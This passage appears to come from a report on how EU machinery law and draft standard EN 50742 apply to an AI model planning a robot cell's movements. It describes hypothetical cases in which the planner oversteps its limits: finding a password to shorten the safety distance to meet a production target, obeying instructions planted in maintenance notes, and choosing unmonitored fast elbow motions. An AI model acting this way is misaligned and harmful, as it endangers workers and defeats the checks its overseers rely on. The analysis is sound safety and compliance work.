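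Even where the integrator clearly has the duty, it cannot complete the assessment alone. According to IEC, a machine's manufacturer usually knows too little about the site where the machine will run, so it typically assesses the overall security risk with the user. The manufacturer may make assumptions about threats at the site, and someone normally has to check there that the countermeasures are adequate. In the example cell, the factory knows who can write maintenance notes and which other machines share the network, and the integrator knows what the planner's account permits. Only the model provider knows how the model behaved in the provider's own tests, so the integrator may have to make access to those results a condition of the purchase.

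Unstated assumptions can mean that no one assesses the planner. Suppose the robot maker's handbook allows only trusted devices to be connected to the controller. The integrator trusts the planner because it comes from a well-known company and passed its trials. The model provider's terms require customers to check the model's output before relying on it. The factory believes the integrator has done this, and the integrator believes the safety controller makes it unnecessary. Each firm could still show an auditor a document covering its own part.

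This division of work is hardest to maintain when the provider replaces the model after commissioning. IEC calls for event-driven or periodic security risk assessments, and lists changing technology, staff turnover and better knowledge of threats among the factors that can make a safety controller more vulnerable. A new model would reasonably count as changed technology, and a published test in which it exceeded its authority more often than the old one as better knowledge of threats. But the provider may not announce the change, and the integrator may have moved on to other customers. In its contracts, the factory can require the provider to give notice before replacing the model and to keep the old version available until the trials have been repeated. It can also pay the integrator to repeat them.

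## Whether a built-in planner is a third party under the EU Machinery Regulation

A manufacturer can sell a robot cell in the European Union without following IEC TS 63074 or ISO 10218, but from 20 January 2027 it must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The safety requirements in sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of Annex III deal with tampering. Section 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", but Article 3, which defines the Regulation's terms, does not define "third party".

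A planner that comes with the cell is probably not a third party. But other clauses in the same two sections apply regardless of who or what causes the danger, and they cover most of the ways a planner could injure someone. In the example cell, these duties fall on the integrator, which counts as the manufacturer because it makes the cell and markets it under its own name.

### Section 1.1.9, on corruption

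Section 1.1.9 has five paragraphs:

| Paragraph | Requirement | In the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connecting another device, directly or through a remote device, must not lead to a hazardous situation | A technician's laptop, and perhaps the cloud computer that runs the model |
| 2 | Hardware that gives access to critical software needs adequate protection against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in it | The safety controller's configuration port |
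| 3 | Software and data that are critical for compliance need the same protection, and the manufacturer must identify them | The safety program, the speed limit and the minimum distance to people |
| 4 | The machine must be able to show at any time which installed software it needs to operate safely | The version of the safety program |
| 5 | The machine must collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to its configuration | A record that the minimum distance has changed |

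Commentators tend to assume that a person causes the corruption. Slides from the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) put these rules under the heading "Eingriffe Dritter" (interference by third parties). Controls, Drives & Automation's *Machinery regulation gets an update* describes unintentional corruption as changes that employees make without malice, and intentional corruption as hacking or social engineering. A planner that shortens the minimum distance to people fits neither description.

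The Regulation itself doesn't limit corruption to these cases, and "accidental or intentional" seems meant to cover every case. If software can't have intentions, the planner's change would count as accidental, and the duty to protect the setting would still apply. The draft of EN 50742, the European standard planned for this section, also treats third parties as only one source of corruption. EVS's *prEN 50742:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body, gives the draft's scope as accidental and intentional corruption, "including malicious third-party actions".

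The Regulation does not define "corruption" either. The better test is whether someone with the authority to do so approved a change, rather than whether it was made through the normal configuration screen with a valid password. An integrator might argue that a change made that way is ordinary use, but that would also excuse a saboteur who had stolen the password.

### Section 1.2.1, on control systems

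Section 1.2.1 begins with a general duty to design control systems so that they prevent hazardous situations. Six points follow:

| Point | Requirement | Example involving the planner |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | The control system must withstand operating stresses and external influences, including malicious attempts from third parties | An attacker's sentence in the maintenance record |
| (b) | A fault in its hardware or logic must not lead to a hazardous situation | The planner software crashes while the arm is moving |
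| (c) | Nor may errors in its logic | The planner puts a waypoint in the wrong place |
| (d) | The manufacturer's risk assessment sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may make dangerous changes to settings | The planner shortens the minimum distance |
| (e) | Foreseeable human errors must not lead to a hazardous situation | An operator gives the planner a careless order |
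| (f) | A log must cover interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload | The log lists a new safety program |

The log in point (f) is only for demonstrating compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request. It does not have to contain the planner's prompts and plans, so a factory that wants these for its own accident investigations has to ask for them in the contract.

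Three further requirements apply only to control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can work with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not cause the machine to act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer must also make it possible to store data on safety-related decisions for one year, but this applies only to software-based safety systems, and the planner is not one.

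The section ends by listing dangers that need particular attention in any machine, such as unexpected starts and obstructed stops, and by requiring that faulty wireless connections not create hazards. The list includes a rule that no "piece held by the machinery" may fall or be ejected, which covers the metal blank that the planner drops on the worker. IEC TS 63074 leaves this case out because no safety function fails.

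This item also widens section 1.1.9, which protects software and data that are critical for compliance with any relevant requirement in Annex III. If the planner's output is all that keeps the gripper from opening above the walkway, the planner's software is arguably critical. If so, the integrator must identify it as critical and protect it adequately. Alternatively, the integrator can add a separate interlock that keeps the gripper closed there, which is probably easier than showing that a language model will never command it to open.

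### A planner supplied with the machine

The wording of section 1.2.1(a) gives three reasons not to call a built-in planner a third party.

The first is that malicious attempts appear there as an example of *external* influences, and the planner is part of the control system. Article 3 supports this by treating a machine as legally complete even if it still lacks the software for its specific application, as long as the manufacturer foresaw that application. Such software is evidently meant to become part of the machine.

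The attempt must also be *malicious*, and that word hardly describes a planner that shortens a protective distance to produce 400 parts by the end of the shift.

A *third party* is ordinarily a person or organisation outside a relationship, in this case the one between manufacturer and customer. Recital 25, in the Regulation's explanatory introduction, refers to risks "provoked by malicious third parties" and limits manufacturers' duties to proportionate measures that protect the product's safety. The recital makes more sense if these third parties are people who attack the machine than if they include parts of the machine, such as a built-in planner.

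The planner often comes from a different company than the arm or the cell, but that alone doesn't make it a third party. The integrator chose the planner and sells it as part of the cell, and Recital 33 requires manufacturers to assess how components interact.

A court could still give the purpose of protecting workers priority over the wording, and treat any capable adversary as a third party. It would have to read three terms beyond their ordinary meaning, and it would have little reason to do that if another clause already covered the planner.

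### A planner in the cloud

The example cell's model runs on a computer outside the factory. That computer may be a "remote device" under the first paragraph of section 1.1.9, but the Regulation does not define the term, and whether the paragraph covers the computer depends largely on how one reads "connection".

On a narrow reading, the paragraph covers only the effects of connecting something, so that plugging in a laptop, for example, must not start the arm. On a broad reading, it also covers whatever arrives over the connection, including a plan to hold a blank above the walkway. The broad reading fits the paragraph's purpose better, since a dangerous remote device causes harm mainly through what it sends.

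The broad reading would be demanding. Section 1.2.1(a) applies "where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks", and covers malicious attempts only if they are reasonably foreseeable. The first paragraph of section 1.1.9 has neither limit and doesn't require malice. A machine could therefore fail to meet it because of a harmful plan from the cloud, even if nobody intended harm or could have predicted the plan.

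It would also make the paragraph's application depend on where the model runs. If the integrator supplied the same model on a computer in the control cabinet, that computer would be part of the machine and not "another device", so the paragraph would no longer apply to it, although the worker would be in the same danger.

The duty concerns the design of the machine, wherever the model runs. According to the scope published by BSI, the British standards body, EN 50742 covers a machine's interfaces to external systems and services but not those systems or services themselves. An integrator following the standard would have to control what the planner's cloud connection can do to the cell, but the standard would set no requirements for the company that runs the model.

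Under section 1.2.6, a network interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation or cause the machine to drop a piece it is holding. The arm therefore has to keep its grip on the blank if the cloud service stops responding.

### A planner that obeys someone else's text

An attacker who writes an instruction in a maintenance note for the arm to hold a blank over the worker is plainly a malicious third party under section 1.2.1(a). The attempt reaches the arm through the planner, but the clause does not require the third party to access the control system directly. A manufacturer would also struggle to call the attempt unforeseeable after the experiments with printed notes and simulated kitchen robots.

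Point (a) also covers "intended and unintended external influences", so the integrator has to design for the same sentence written by an honest technician, even though that would not be a malicious attempt. It helps that the duty does not depend on the writer's motive, because investigators may never find out who wrote the note or why.

A manufacturer could reply that the control system did withstand the influence, since nobody altered any software and the planner read the notes as designed. This defence is weak because the section's general duty is to prevent hazardous situations, and a blank above the worker is one whether or not anyone changed the code.

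The planner can be treated as the carrier of a third party's attempt only if that party's text influenced it. If the planner pursues a production target by unauthorised means without such influence, no third party is involved.

### Changes that the machine makes to its own settings

The regulation may cover a built-in planner's changes to safety settings even if the planner is not a third party. Section 1.2.1(d) prohibits dangerous changes to settings or rules "generated by the machinery or related product or by operators". This could apply if the planner finds the safety controller's password and shortens the minimum distance to people.

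The English wording is slightly ambiguous, because the machine could be generating either the changes or the settings. If it meant the settings, the manufacturer's own minimum distance would be unprotected against changes by the machine, which makes little sense. The list at the end of the section repeats the rule with a comma before "generated", which suggests that the changes come from the machine. The list also states that such changes "shall be prevented", so instructing the planner to leave the settings alone would not be enough.

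Annex III defines an operator as the "person or persons" who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. This definition includes a technician who tampers with the safety controller but excludes the planner. Point (d) covers both the technician and the planner because it names the machine as well as its operators, and it is the closest the two sections come to describing an insider.

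"Reasonably foreseeable misuse", which manufacturers must design for, doesn't fit a planner either, because the definition covers only misuse that may result from "readily predictable human behaviour". But the requirements of Annex III also apply in "foreseeable abnormal situations", a phrase that doesn't mention humans. An integrator would therefore gain little by arguing that a planner's unauthorised acts are not misuse, however predictable they have become since the incidents of 2026. People can also misuse a planner in predictable ways, for example by giving it careless orders.

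Harmful commands that leave the settings unchanged are harder to classify. Point (c) applies to a planner that holds a blank over the walkway if this counts as an error in the control system's logic. A planner that misjudges the position has made such an error. It is less clear whether a planner has made one when it correctly calculates how to reach an unauthorised goal, though safety engineers might call this a systematic fault. The rule against dropping held pieces avoids this question because it applies whatever the cause.

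The limit on the machine's task and movement space would be useful here, but it applies only to self-evolving systems, another term that Article 3 leaves undefined. A planner that learns from each shift would presumably qualify, but a language model that doesn't change between updates may not, even though it plans a new route every time. Annex II of the Regulation lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", which suggests that using machine learning isn't enough. The French mechanical engineering standards association has published a guide that clarifies the term, according to EUROGIP's *Machine safety* (2025), but the guide does not bind a court.

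If the limit applies, the integrator has to define the space carefully, because a space that covers everything within the arm's reach would include the walkway. If the definition also specified tasks, allowing the arm to cross the walkway only with an empty gripper, the dangerous movement would fall outside the permitted space.

Whether the planner counts as a third party therefore has little effect on whether the integrator has a duty to prevent the harm, but it has more effect on how thoroughly the integrator works. Section 1.1.9 requires "adequate" protection. A password may look adequate if the risk assessment lists only outsiders and careless employees, but it looks much weaker if the assessment also lists the planner. An integrator checking for errors may test a sample of ordinary situations, whereas one expecting an adversary would look for situations in which the protection fails.

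### A planner added after delivery

Suppose that a factory buys a cell in which the robot repeats a fixed path, and connects a planner to it two years later. If this is a "substantial modification", whoever makes it has to carry out a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that a machine meets the requirements. According to NSAI, the Irish standards body, the user then becomes the manufacturer of the parts that the change affects. Article 3 sets four conditions:

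1. *Someone modifies the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into use.* Adding a planner meets this condition.
2. *The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the modification.* This depends on the product. A robot maker that sells a controller with a built-in computer for customers' own AI applications has foreseen that customers will add some, though perhaps not one that chooses every movement.
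3. *The modification affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.* A planner will usually do this, because the arm no longer keeps to one path that an engineer has examined.
4. *The new hazard or increased risk requires certain protective measures.* These are either guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or measures to ensure stability or mechanical strength.

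The fourth condition is the hardest to apply. If the factory must add a load sensor and connect it to the safety controller to keep blanks away from the walkway, the modification is substantial. But if the fence and scanner already protect people from every movement the arm can make, and the only new danger is that the planner could log in to the safety controller, the factory could remove that danger by moving the configuration port to another network. This change is not a guard, and it would be hard to call it a protective device, so the modification might not be substantial even though the planner could disable every protection in the cell.

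Recital 26 is broader because it refers to "new significant protective measures" of any kind, which could include separating the networks. But a recital helps to interpret a definition and does not replace it. A factory that lists the planner as a threat agent is more likely to find that it needs new protective devices and so has to pay for a new assessment, which gives it an incentive not to examine the planner thoroughly.

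After a substantial modification, the factory would be in the same legal position as the integrator in the example cell, and its planner would count as built in. It would not have to repeat tests on machines in the assembly that the planner does not affect. If the modification is not substantial, the planner looks more like "another device" under section 1.1.9. The original manufacturer should then have designed the cell so that connecting the planner would not create a hazard, but it could hardly have tested a planner it did not know about. Article 5 lets EU countries set their own rules for protecting workers who use machines, so the factory may also have duties as an employer.

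Replacing the cloud model raises the same issue. Under Recital 32, the original risk assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at the time of sale, so an integrator who expects the provider to update the model should assess those updates in advance. If nobody foresaw the replacement and it made new protective devices necessary, the model provider might even count as the one who modified the machine. It would be awkward to apply that definition to a company that has never seen the cell, and the provider would certainly contest it.

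### The AI Act's third parties

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider has to protect the AI system, so the system itself can hardly be the third party. Article 15 also lists attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. It is therefore a better guide to prompt injection than sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, but not a better guide to a planner acting on an unauthorised goal.

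These requirements will probably apply to machinery manufacturers only indirectly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. For products under the laws in Section A, the high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the reason for the move, that applying the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation together might lead to overlaps. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation) that are due to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) concludes that the Machinery Regulation becomes the main framework for AI systems that perform a safety function in a machine.

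The planner in the example cell doesn't perform a safety function. Under recital 7 of the Omnibus, an AI system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for automation or performance optimisation do not qualify, and being part of a regulated machine is not enough. The planner's purpose is automation, so it would probably fall outside the AI requirements even though it directs a moving arm. The AI Act's original definition of a safety component also covered components whose failure endangers people, which could easily include a planner, but the recital describes that definition as too unclear and likely to be too broad.

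An integrator could bring the planner back into the high-risk category by giving it a safety task, such as keeping loads away from the walkway. This is another reason to give that task to a separate device.

### Overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

Recital 25 of the Machinery Regulation allows for other EU cybersecurity laws. The main one for a robot cell is the Cyber Resilience Act, which applies to products with digital elements. IHK's *Horizontal trifft auf Vertikal* (2025), a presentation from the German chambers of commerce, tells manufacturers to consider this Act when they apply section 1.1.9. IBF Solutions, an Austrian and German machinery-safety consultancy, points out that the Act's definition of a product includes its "remote data processing solutions". That could bring the cloud-hosted part of a planner under the Act. But the Act counts remote processing only if the manufacturer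 designed the software or was responsible for its design, so a general-purpose model from another company may not be covered.

The Act's Annex I also requires products to protect data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised. This wording fits the planner better than wording about third parties, because it depends on whether the user authorised the change and not on who made it. The table compares the provisions.

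| Provision | What needs protection | Whose actions it covers | Can the planner be the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1(a) | The control system | External influences, including malicious third parties | Hardly, if it is built in |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.2.1(d) | Safety settings and rules | The machine and its operators | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation, 1.1.9 | Hardware, software and data critical for compliance | Anyone's or anything's | Yes |
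| AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk AI system | Unauthorised third parties | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Annex I | Data, commands, programs and configuration | Anyone or anything without the user's authorisation | Yes |

According to a recital of the Cyber Resilience Act, complying with the Act could help a manufacturer meet sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of the Machinery Regulation, provided that the manufacturer demonstrates this. Such evidence would help with the safety controller's settings but would do little about the falling blank, because the user has authorised the planner to open the gripper.

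### Dates and official guidance

The Machinery Regulation entered into force in July 2023. According to the European Commission, it applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive. A cell that goes on the market before then falls under the Directive, which has no equivalent of section 1.1.9. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, apply from 11 December 2027. For most of 2027, manufacturers will therefore have to protect machines against corruption under the Machinery Regulation alone.

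There is no sign of a delay to the corruption rules. The EU's May 2026 consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation lists only one amendment, on internal market emergencies. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last updated on 11 November 2026, reports delays to the Commission's guide but none to the requirements.

Manufacturers that follow harmonised standards are presumed to comply, but these standards may also leave gaps. After an April 2026 meeting of the Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, CECE's *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026) reported that standards with gaps would be cited "with restrictions". Reviewers are checking specifically for gaps on cybersecurity, AI-based safety functions and autonomous behaviour. A manufacturer relying on such a standard would have to show by other means that its planner meets the requirements.

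On 5 November 2026, the Machinery Expert Group approved a chapter of the Commission's guide on section 1.1.9 and on points (a) and (f) of section 1.2.1, and the Commission released it as a temporary, partial publication. *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* (Stein and Sonnenburg, 2025) describes the guide as "the interpretation of the Regulation", though IBF Solutions notes that it isn't legally binding.

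The chapter covers the clause on third parties. It does not cover point (d), which deals with changes the machine makes to its own settings, or the limit on task and movement space. In October, the guide's editors had not fully agreed on a draft about AI-supported safety functions. The Commission expected to publish the whole guide by the end of 2026. If the remaining chapters are late, manufacturers will start applying the Regulation with official advice on outside attackers but none on the two clauses that best describe a planner exceeding its authority.

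## Rating the planner under draft standard EN 50742

CENELEC is preparing EN 50742, *Safety of machinery – Protection against corruption*, to give manufacturers a practical way to meet section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation and the related points of section 1.2.1. A designer using it rates how easily an attacker could corrupt each safety function, taking the attacker's access into account. The IEC 62443 security levels don't include access, so the new method suits a planner better. But it helps only if the designer lists the planner as an attacker and chooses the right one of two permitted approaches.

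### Status

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) set a first deadline of 20 January 2026. CENELEC missed it; its draft was open for comment until 27 February. Draft minutes of the *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) give October 2026 as the target for publication and mention efforts to have the standard cited in the EU's Official Journal before the Regulation starts to apply in January 2027. Until it is cited, following the standard gives a manufacturer no presumption of conformity.

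IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, last amended on 5 October 2026, reports that the final draft is in the approval vote. Under CENELEC's *Finalization and implementation of European Standards*, a text counts as ratified five weeks after CENELEC circulates a positive result. If the vote was still running on 5 October, ratification could not come before 9 November, so the October target probably could not be met. No announcement of publication seems to have followed, but manufacturers should check the Official Journal before relying on the standard.

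The details below come from the draft of December 2025, and CENELEC may have changed some of them in the final draft.

### The wording of the scope

The EVS catalogue entry quoted earlier describes the scope as including "malicious third-party actions". That phrase predates the draft and appears in the description of the project that CENELEC approved on 13 December 2023. The draft's scope clause covers "accidental and intentional (including malicious) corruption" and does not mention third parties. BSI's *BS EN 50742 Safety of machinery* and VDE Verlag's German catalogue both reproduce this newer wording.

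The older wording did not exclude other attackers, but it would have encouraged designers to think only of outsiders. The newer wording allows corruption to be intentional without being malicious, so it can cover a planner that shortens the minimum distance to people in order to meet a production target. CENELEC defines corruption as an "accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data" that could lead to a hazardous situation. The planner's change is illegitimate if nobody with authority approved it. CENELEC also counts software processes among the "entities" that can intervene in a machine.

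Some designers may still leave the planner out, because the draft does not name a machine's own components as possible attackers. IBF Solutions describes the aim as protecting control functions against "external unauthorised interference", and designers who rely on that summary will look for attackers outside the machine.

The definition of corruption also excludes some of the harm a planner can do. When the planner opens the gripper above the worker, it does not change any safety setting, and CENELEC does not count normal operational changes as interventions. Designers must assess threats only by their effect on functional safety, on the principle that vulnerabilities "cannot create new hazards". The risk of the falling blank therefore belongs in the ordinary risk assessment, as it does under IEC TS 63074.

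The draft is clearer than the Regulation about what counts as a connection. A connection can be "physical, logical and indirect", and the examples include cloud services. This supports the broad reading of section 1.1.9, which includes whatever arrives over a link. It also means a designer should examine any path from the planner to the safety controller that runs through the robot controller.

### From attack potential to a level

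The designer begins with the machine's ordinary risk assessment, which has already identified the hazards and the safety functions that reduce them. The method then has four steps:

1. *Identify the critical assets.* In the example cell, these include the safety program, the speed limit, the minimum distance to people and the signals from the laser scanner, as well as every interface through which someone could change them.
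2. *Estimate the attack potential.* This depends on the exposure of the machine, the attacker's capability and the window of opportunity, meaning the time available for an attack.
3. *Assign a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3 to each safety function.* The level also depends on how badly someone could be hurt if the function failed.
4. *Choose the measures.* The draft has a list of minimum measures for each level.

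The designer must consider only the likelihood that an attempted attack would succeed, and ignore the probability that anyone will attempt one, because CENELEC considers that probability unpredictable. The designer therefore does not have to estimate how often a planner will exceed its authority, which is the hardest estimate in an IEC 62443-3-2 assessment. A designer who excludes the planner as a threat agent because it behaved well in trials is arguably still relying on the probability of an attempt.

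Test bodies are already applying this rule. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, runs an institute that tests and certifies machines. Its *Grundsätze für die Prüfung und Zertifizierung des Schutzes vor Korrumpierung* (2026), a checklist based on the draft, has 66 test criteria. One forbids manufacturers from considering how likely they are to be targeted. Manufacturers must also document internal interfaces, which should alert an examiner to the link between the planner's computer and the safety controller. But no criterion requires a list of possible attackers, so an examiner could pass a file that describes the planner only as equipment.

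The table condenses the draft's descriptions of the levels. SRSL 0 is missing because it is only for completely isolated safety systems.

| Attack potential | If the injury is reversible | If the injury is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Low | SRSL 1 | SRSL 1 |
| Moderate | SRSL 1 | SRSL 2 |
| Significant | SRSL 2 | SRSL 3 |
| Critical | SRSL 3 | SRSL 3 |

### The example cell, rated twice

Suppose the integrator replaces the cloud model with a smaller one on the industrial computer and connects the cell to no outside network. Technicians type work orders and notes at the operator's panel. The safety controller's configuration port is on the cell's internal network, which the industrial computer also uses. The safety function being rated stops the arm when someone comes too close. If an attacker disabled it, the arm could kill that person, so the injury is irreversible.

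The scores here are illustrative because the tables for scoring the three factors are in Annex B, which the free preview leaves out. Each factor scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high). A total of 3 or 4 means a low attack potential, 5 or 6 moderate, 7 or 8 significant, and 9 critical.

| Factor | Outside attacker | Planner | Planner, after the integrator moves the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1 (no outside connection) | 3 (constant connection) | 1 (no direct connection) |
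| Capability | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 (service visits only) | 3 (every shift, without limit) | 1 (service visits only) |
| Total | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Attack potential | Low | Significant | Low |
| Level | SRSL 1 | SRSL 3 | SRSL 1 |

The cell and the attacker's capability are the same in the first two columns, so the level rises from 1 to 3 only because of the planner's position.

A designer thinking only of outsiders might even choose SRSL 0, for which CENELEC gives "completely isolated networks within the machine" as an example. No particular measures would then be mandatory for this safety function. Designers could easily make this mistake because they also have to define a "security context", the protection that the machine's surroundings provide, and may use it to rule out threats. A locked building and an isolated network rule out most outsiders but not a planner already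 on the network. DGUV's examiners could catch the mistake, because they check whether the security context is plausible.

On the illustrative scale, the planner would get SRSL 3 whatever its capability, because even the lowest capability score would give a total of 7. The integrator would therefore not need to estimate the capability, which is still unmeasured. This holds only if the scores are added. If Annex B instead lets the weakest factor determine the attack potential, a planner with low capability would get SRSL 1, and the integrator would have to estimate its capability.

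In the third column, the integrator has moved the configuration port to a separate connector that only a technician's laptop uses. The planner could no longer log in to the safety controller directly, but it could still try to reach it by leaving a file for the laptop to pick up. CENELEC requires designers to eliminate vulnerabilities where possible before mitigating them, and gives removing unnecessary interfaces as an example. Moving the port is therefore the option to consider before the stricter measures for SRSL 3.

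By contrast, adding the planner may not change the level for the original example cell, which has a cloud link. Under the draft, SRSL 3 can be used for connections to untrusted networks such as the internet. If the safety controller is reachable from the network with the cloud link, an outside attacker may already justify SRSL 3. DGUV sets the level for each safety function by the highest attack potential, so the planner would not raise it in that case. Listing the planner makes the most difference for an offline cell, whose designer has the least reason to worry about outside attackers.

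Published worked examples could make such ratings more consistent. According to IBF Solutions, Annex C covers a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, and more examples are being prepared for later versions.

### Approach A and Approach B

The method above, with its SRSLs, is Approach A. CENELEC wrote it for manufacturers who do not use IEC 62443 and Approach B for those who do, but a manufacturer may use either. Both start with a threat assessment, but only Approach A turns the result into a level for each safety function. Under Approach B, the manufacturer follows the development process in part 4-1 of IEC 62443 and meets a fixed selection of requirements from parts 3-3 and 4-2.

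This selection is the same whether the attacker is an outsider or a planner on the safety controller's network. It sets security level 2 for identification and authentication, use control, system integrity and resource availability, and level 1 for restricted data flow and timely response. It includes no confidentiality requirements. Under Approach B, listing the planner as an attacker may lead the designer to add measures, but it does not raise the minimum.

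For the complete machine, the selection also omits SR 1.2, on identifying software processes and devices, an omission that matters for a planner. The only identification requirement at that level is SR 1.1, which covers human users. The selection includes the corresponding component requirement, CR 1.2, but that concerns a component's ability to prove its own identity. The safety controller must enforce permissions for software users under SR 2.1, but nothing on the list for the complete machine requires it to verify which software is connecting. An integrator who chooses Approach B should add SR 1.2.

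Approach A is stricter on this point. From SRSL 1, the machine must authenticate software as well as people, and at SRSL 3 it must authenticate each of them uniquely. Approach B requires network segmentation and least privilege, which Approach A does not list as separate measures, and its audit requirements are better suited to detecting failed attempts. For a planner with high exposure and unlimited time, Approach A therefore protects better against an unidentified program, and Approach B provides better evidence of what the planner tried to do. IBF Solutions calls the two approaches equivalent, which may be true for an outside attacker.

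### Measures against an authenticated planner

Most of the measures in Approach A check that a message, program or user is genuine, and a planner in normal service is genuine. The table shows how the SRSL 3 measures apply to a planner that tries to shorten the minimum distance, first through its own account and then with a technician's password.

| Measure at SRSL 3 | With the planner's own account | With a technician's password |
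|---|---|---|
| Unique authentication | Identifies the planner correctly | Mistakes the planner for the technician |
| Specific privileges for each role | Block the change | Allow the change |
| Cryptographic integrity checks at startup and during operation | Can detect a change that bypasses the normal procedure | May accept the change if the configuration tool also updates the reference value |
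| Protection against altered or replayed messages | Blocks false scanner signals | Blocks false scanner signals |
| Strict validation of inputs | Can reject a distance below a fixed minimum | Can reject a distance below a fixed minimum |
| Signature on critical configuration data | Blocks the change unless the planner can sign it | Blocks the change unless the planner can sign it |

The second column shows that strong authentication is not enough, because CENELEC accepts passwords and PINs at every level and does not require a second proof of identity, even at SRSL 3. If a maintenance note contains the technician's password, the planner can use it to meet the authentication requirement.

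The last three measures can still restrain the planner, depending on how the integrator implements them. Input validation works if the safety controller has a lower limit for the minimum distance and nobody can change that limit through the same port. A signature works if the private key is on a token that the technician takes home. If the key is stored on the industrial computer, the planner may be able to sign its own changes. As long as the planner does not have the scanner's key, message protection would prevent it from replaying old scanner readings, a technique similar to the one Stuxnet used at Natanz.

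Signing the planner's own software gives less protection. Secure boot can confirm that the industrial computer started the program the supplier released, but not that the program's plans will be harmless, and it does not check a model in the cloud. CENELEC applies these measures to safety functions and their interfaces, so the planner's software may not need a signature.

#### What the log has to record

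Logging could help an investigator find out what the planner did, though it cannot stop the planner. The minimum record under Approach A must contain the type of intervention, a timestamp or another way to order events, and any deletion of the log. It does not have to contain the account that made the change. An investigator might therefore learn that the minimum distance changed during the night shift, but not whether the planner or a technician changed it.

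CENELEC also does not require a record of unsuccessful interventions under Approach A, because such attempts leave the safety data unchanged. A planner that tries several accounts before one works would leave a record only of the final change, not of the failed attempts, which are a useful warning sign. Under Approach B, the audit requirements of IEC 62443 would cover those attempts too.

Under both approaches, the manufacturer must keep the records for at least five years. Approach A allows storage outside the machine, for example on a network drive, and requires protection against tampering. An integrator who lists the planner as an attacker should also make sure that the technician's account cannot delete the log, and specify that the log must include refused attempts and the account name for each entry.

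## Is planner misbehaviour a design fault or an attack?

Even with a complete log of an accident, a factory has to decide whether safety or security engineers should handle it. Safety engineers look for a design fault to correct, while security engineers look for an attacker to block. Most planner misbehaviour should go to safety engineers, because the lasting remedy is usually a design change. But their calculations assume that nobody is choosing the dangerous case, and that assumption can be badly wrong for a planner.

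Three events in the example cell show the difficulty:

- *The misreading.* The planner takes a half-open machine door for an open one, and the arm drives a metal blank into it.
- *The injected instruction.* The planner follows a sentence in a supplier's service report and holds a blank above the walkway.
- *The shortcut.* The planner seeks out a motion that the safety functions do not cover, because it finishes the task sooner.

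For the shortcut, suppose the safety controller monitors the speed of the gripper but not the arm's elbow. From a few positions, the arm can reach its next waypoint sooner by swinging its elbow quickly while the gripper moves slowly. The integrator calculated the minimum distance to people assuming that the whole arm stays below the monitored speed, but a faster elbow takes longer to stop. If stopping takes an extra 0.3 seconds, a worker walking at 1.6 metres per second gets about half a metre closer to the moving arm than the integrator intended. The planner has changed no settings and sent only commands that its role permits.

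### Random and systematic failures

IEC 61508, the general standard for the functional safety of electronic control systems, divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Ladkin (2018) reproduces the definitions in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety. A random hardware failure happens at an unpredictable time because a part has degraded. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can remove it. Repairing the machine without such a change will usually leave the cause in place.

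Ladkin points out that any failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic unless it is a random hardware failure. There is no separate category for failures that someone causes deliberately.

The planner is not a safety-related system, so neither definition strictly applies to it. But the speed monitor is part of one, and the integrator's specification for the monitor omitted the elbow. IEC 61508 lists human error in the safety requirements as a cause of systematic failure, so the shortcut exposes a systematic failure of the monitor. An engineer can confirm this by sending the same waypoints again, because the elbow will swing just as fast whether the commands come from a planner or a technician.

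Engineers include only random failures when they calculate a safety function's failure rate. According to the safety consultancy exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee decided to leave out systematic failures. According to a note in IEC 61508, the events that lead to these failures are hard to predict. Engineers instead try to prevent them through careful specification, review and testing.

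### Malevolent or unauthorised action

IEC 61508's clause on hazard analysis covers deliberate harm. It requires engineers to identify the hazards of the equipment and its control system under all reasonably foreseeable circumstances, including faults, misuse and "malevolent or unauthorised action". The book chapter *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces the text.

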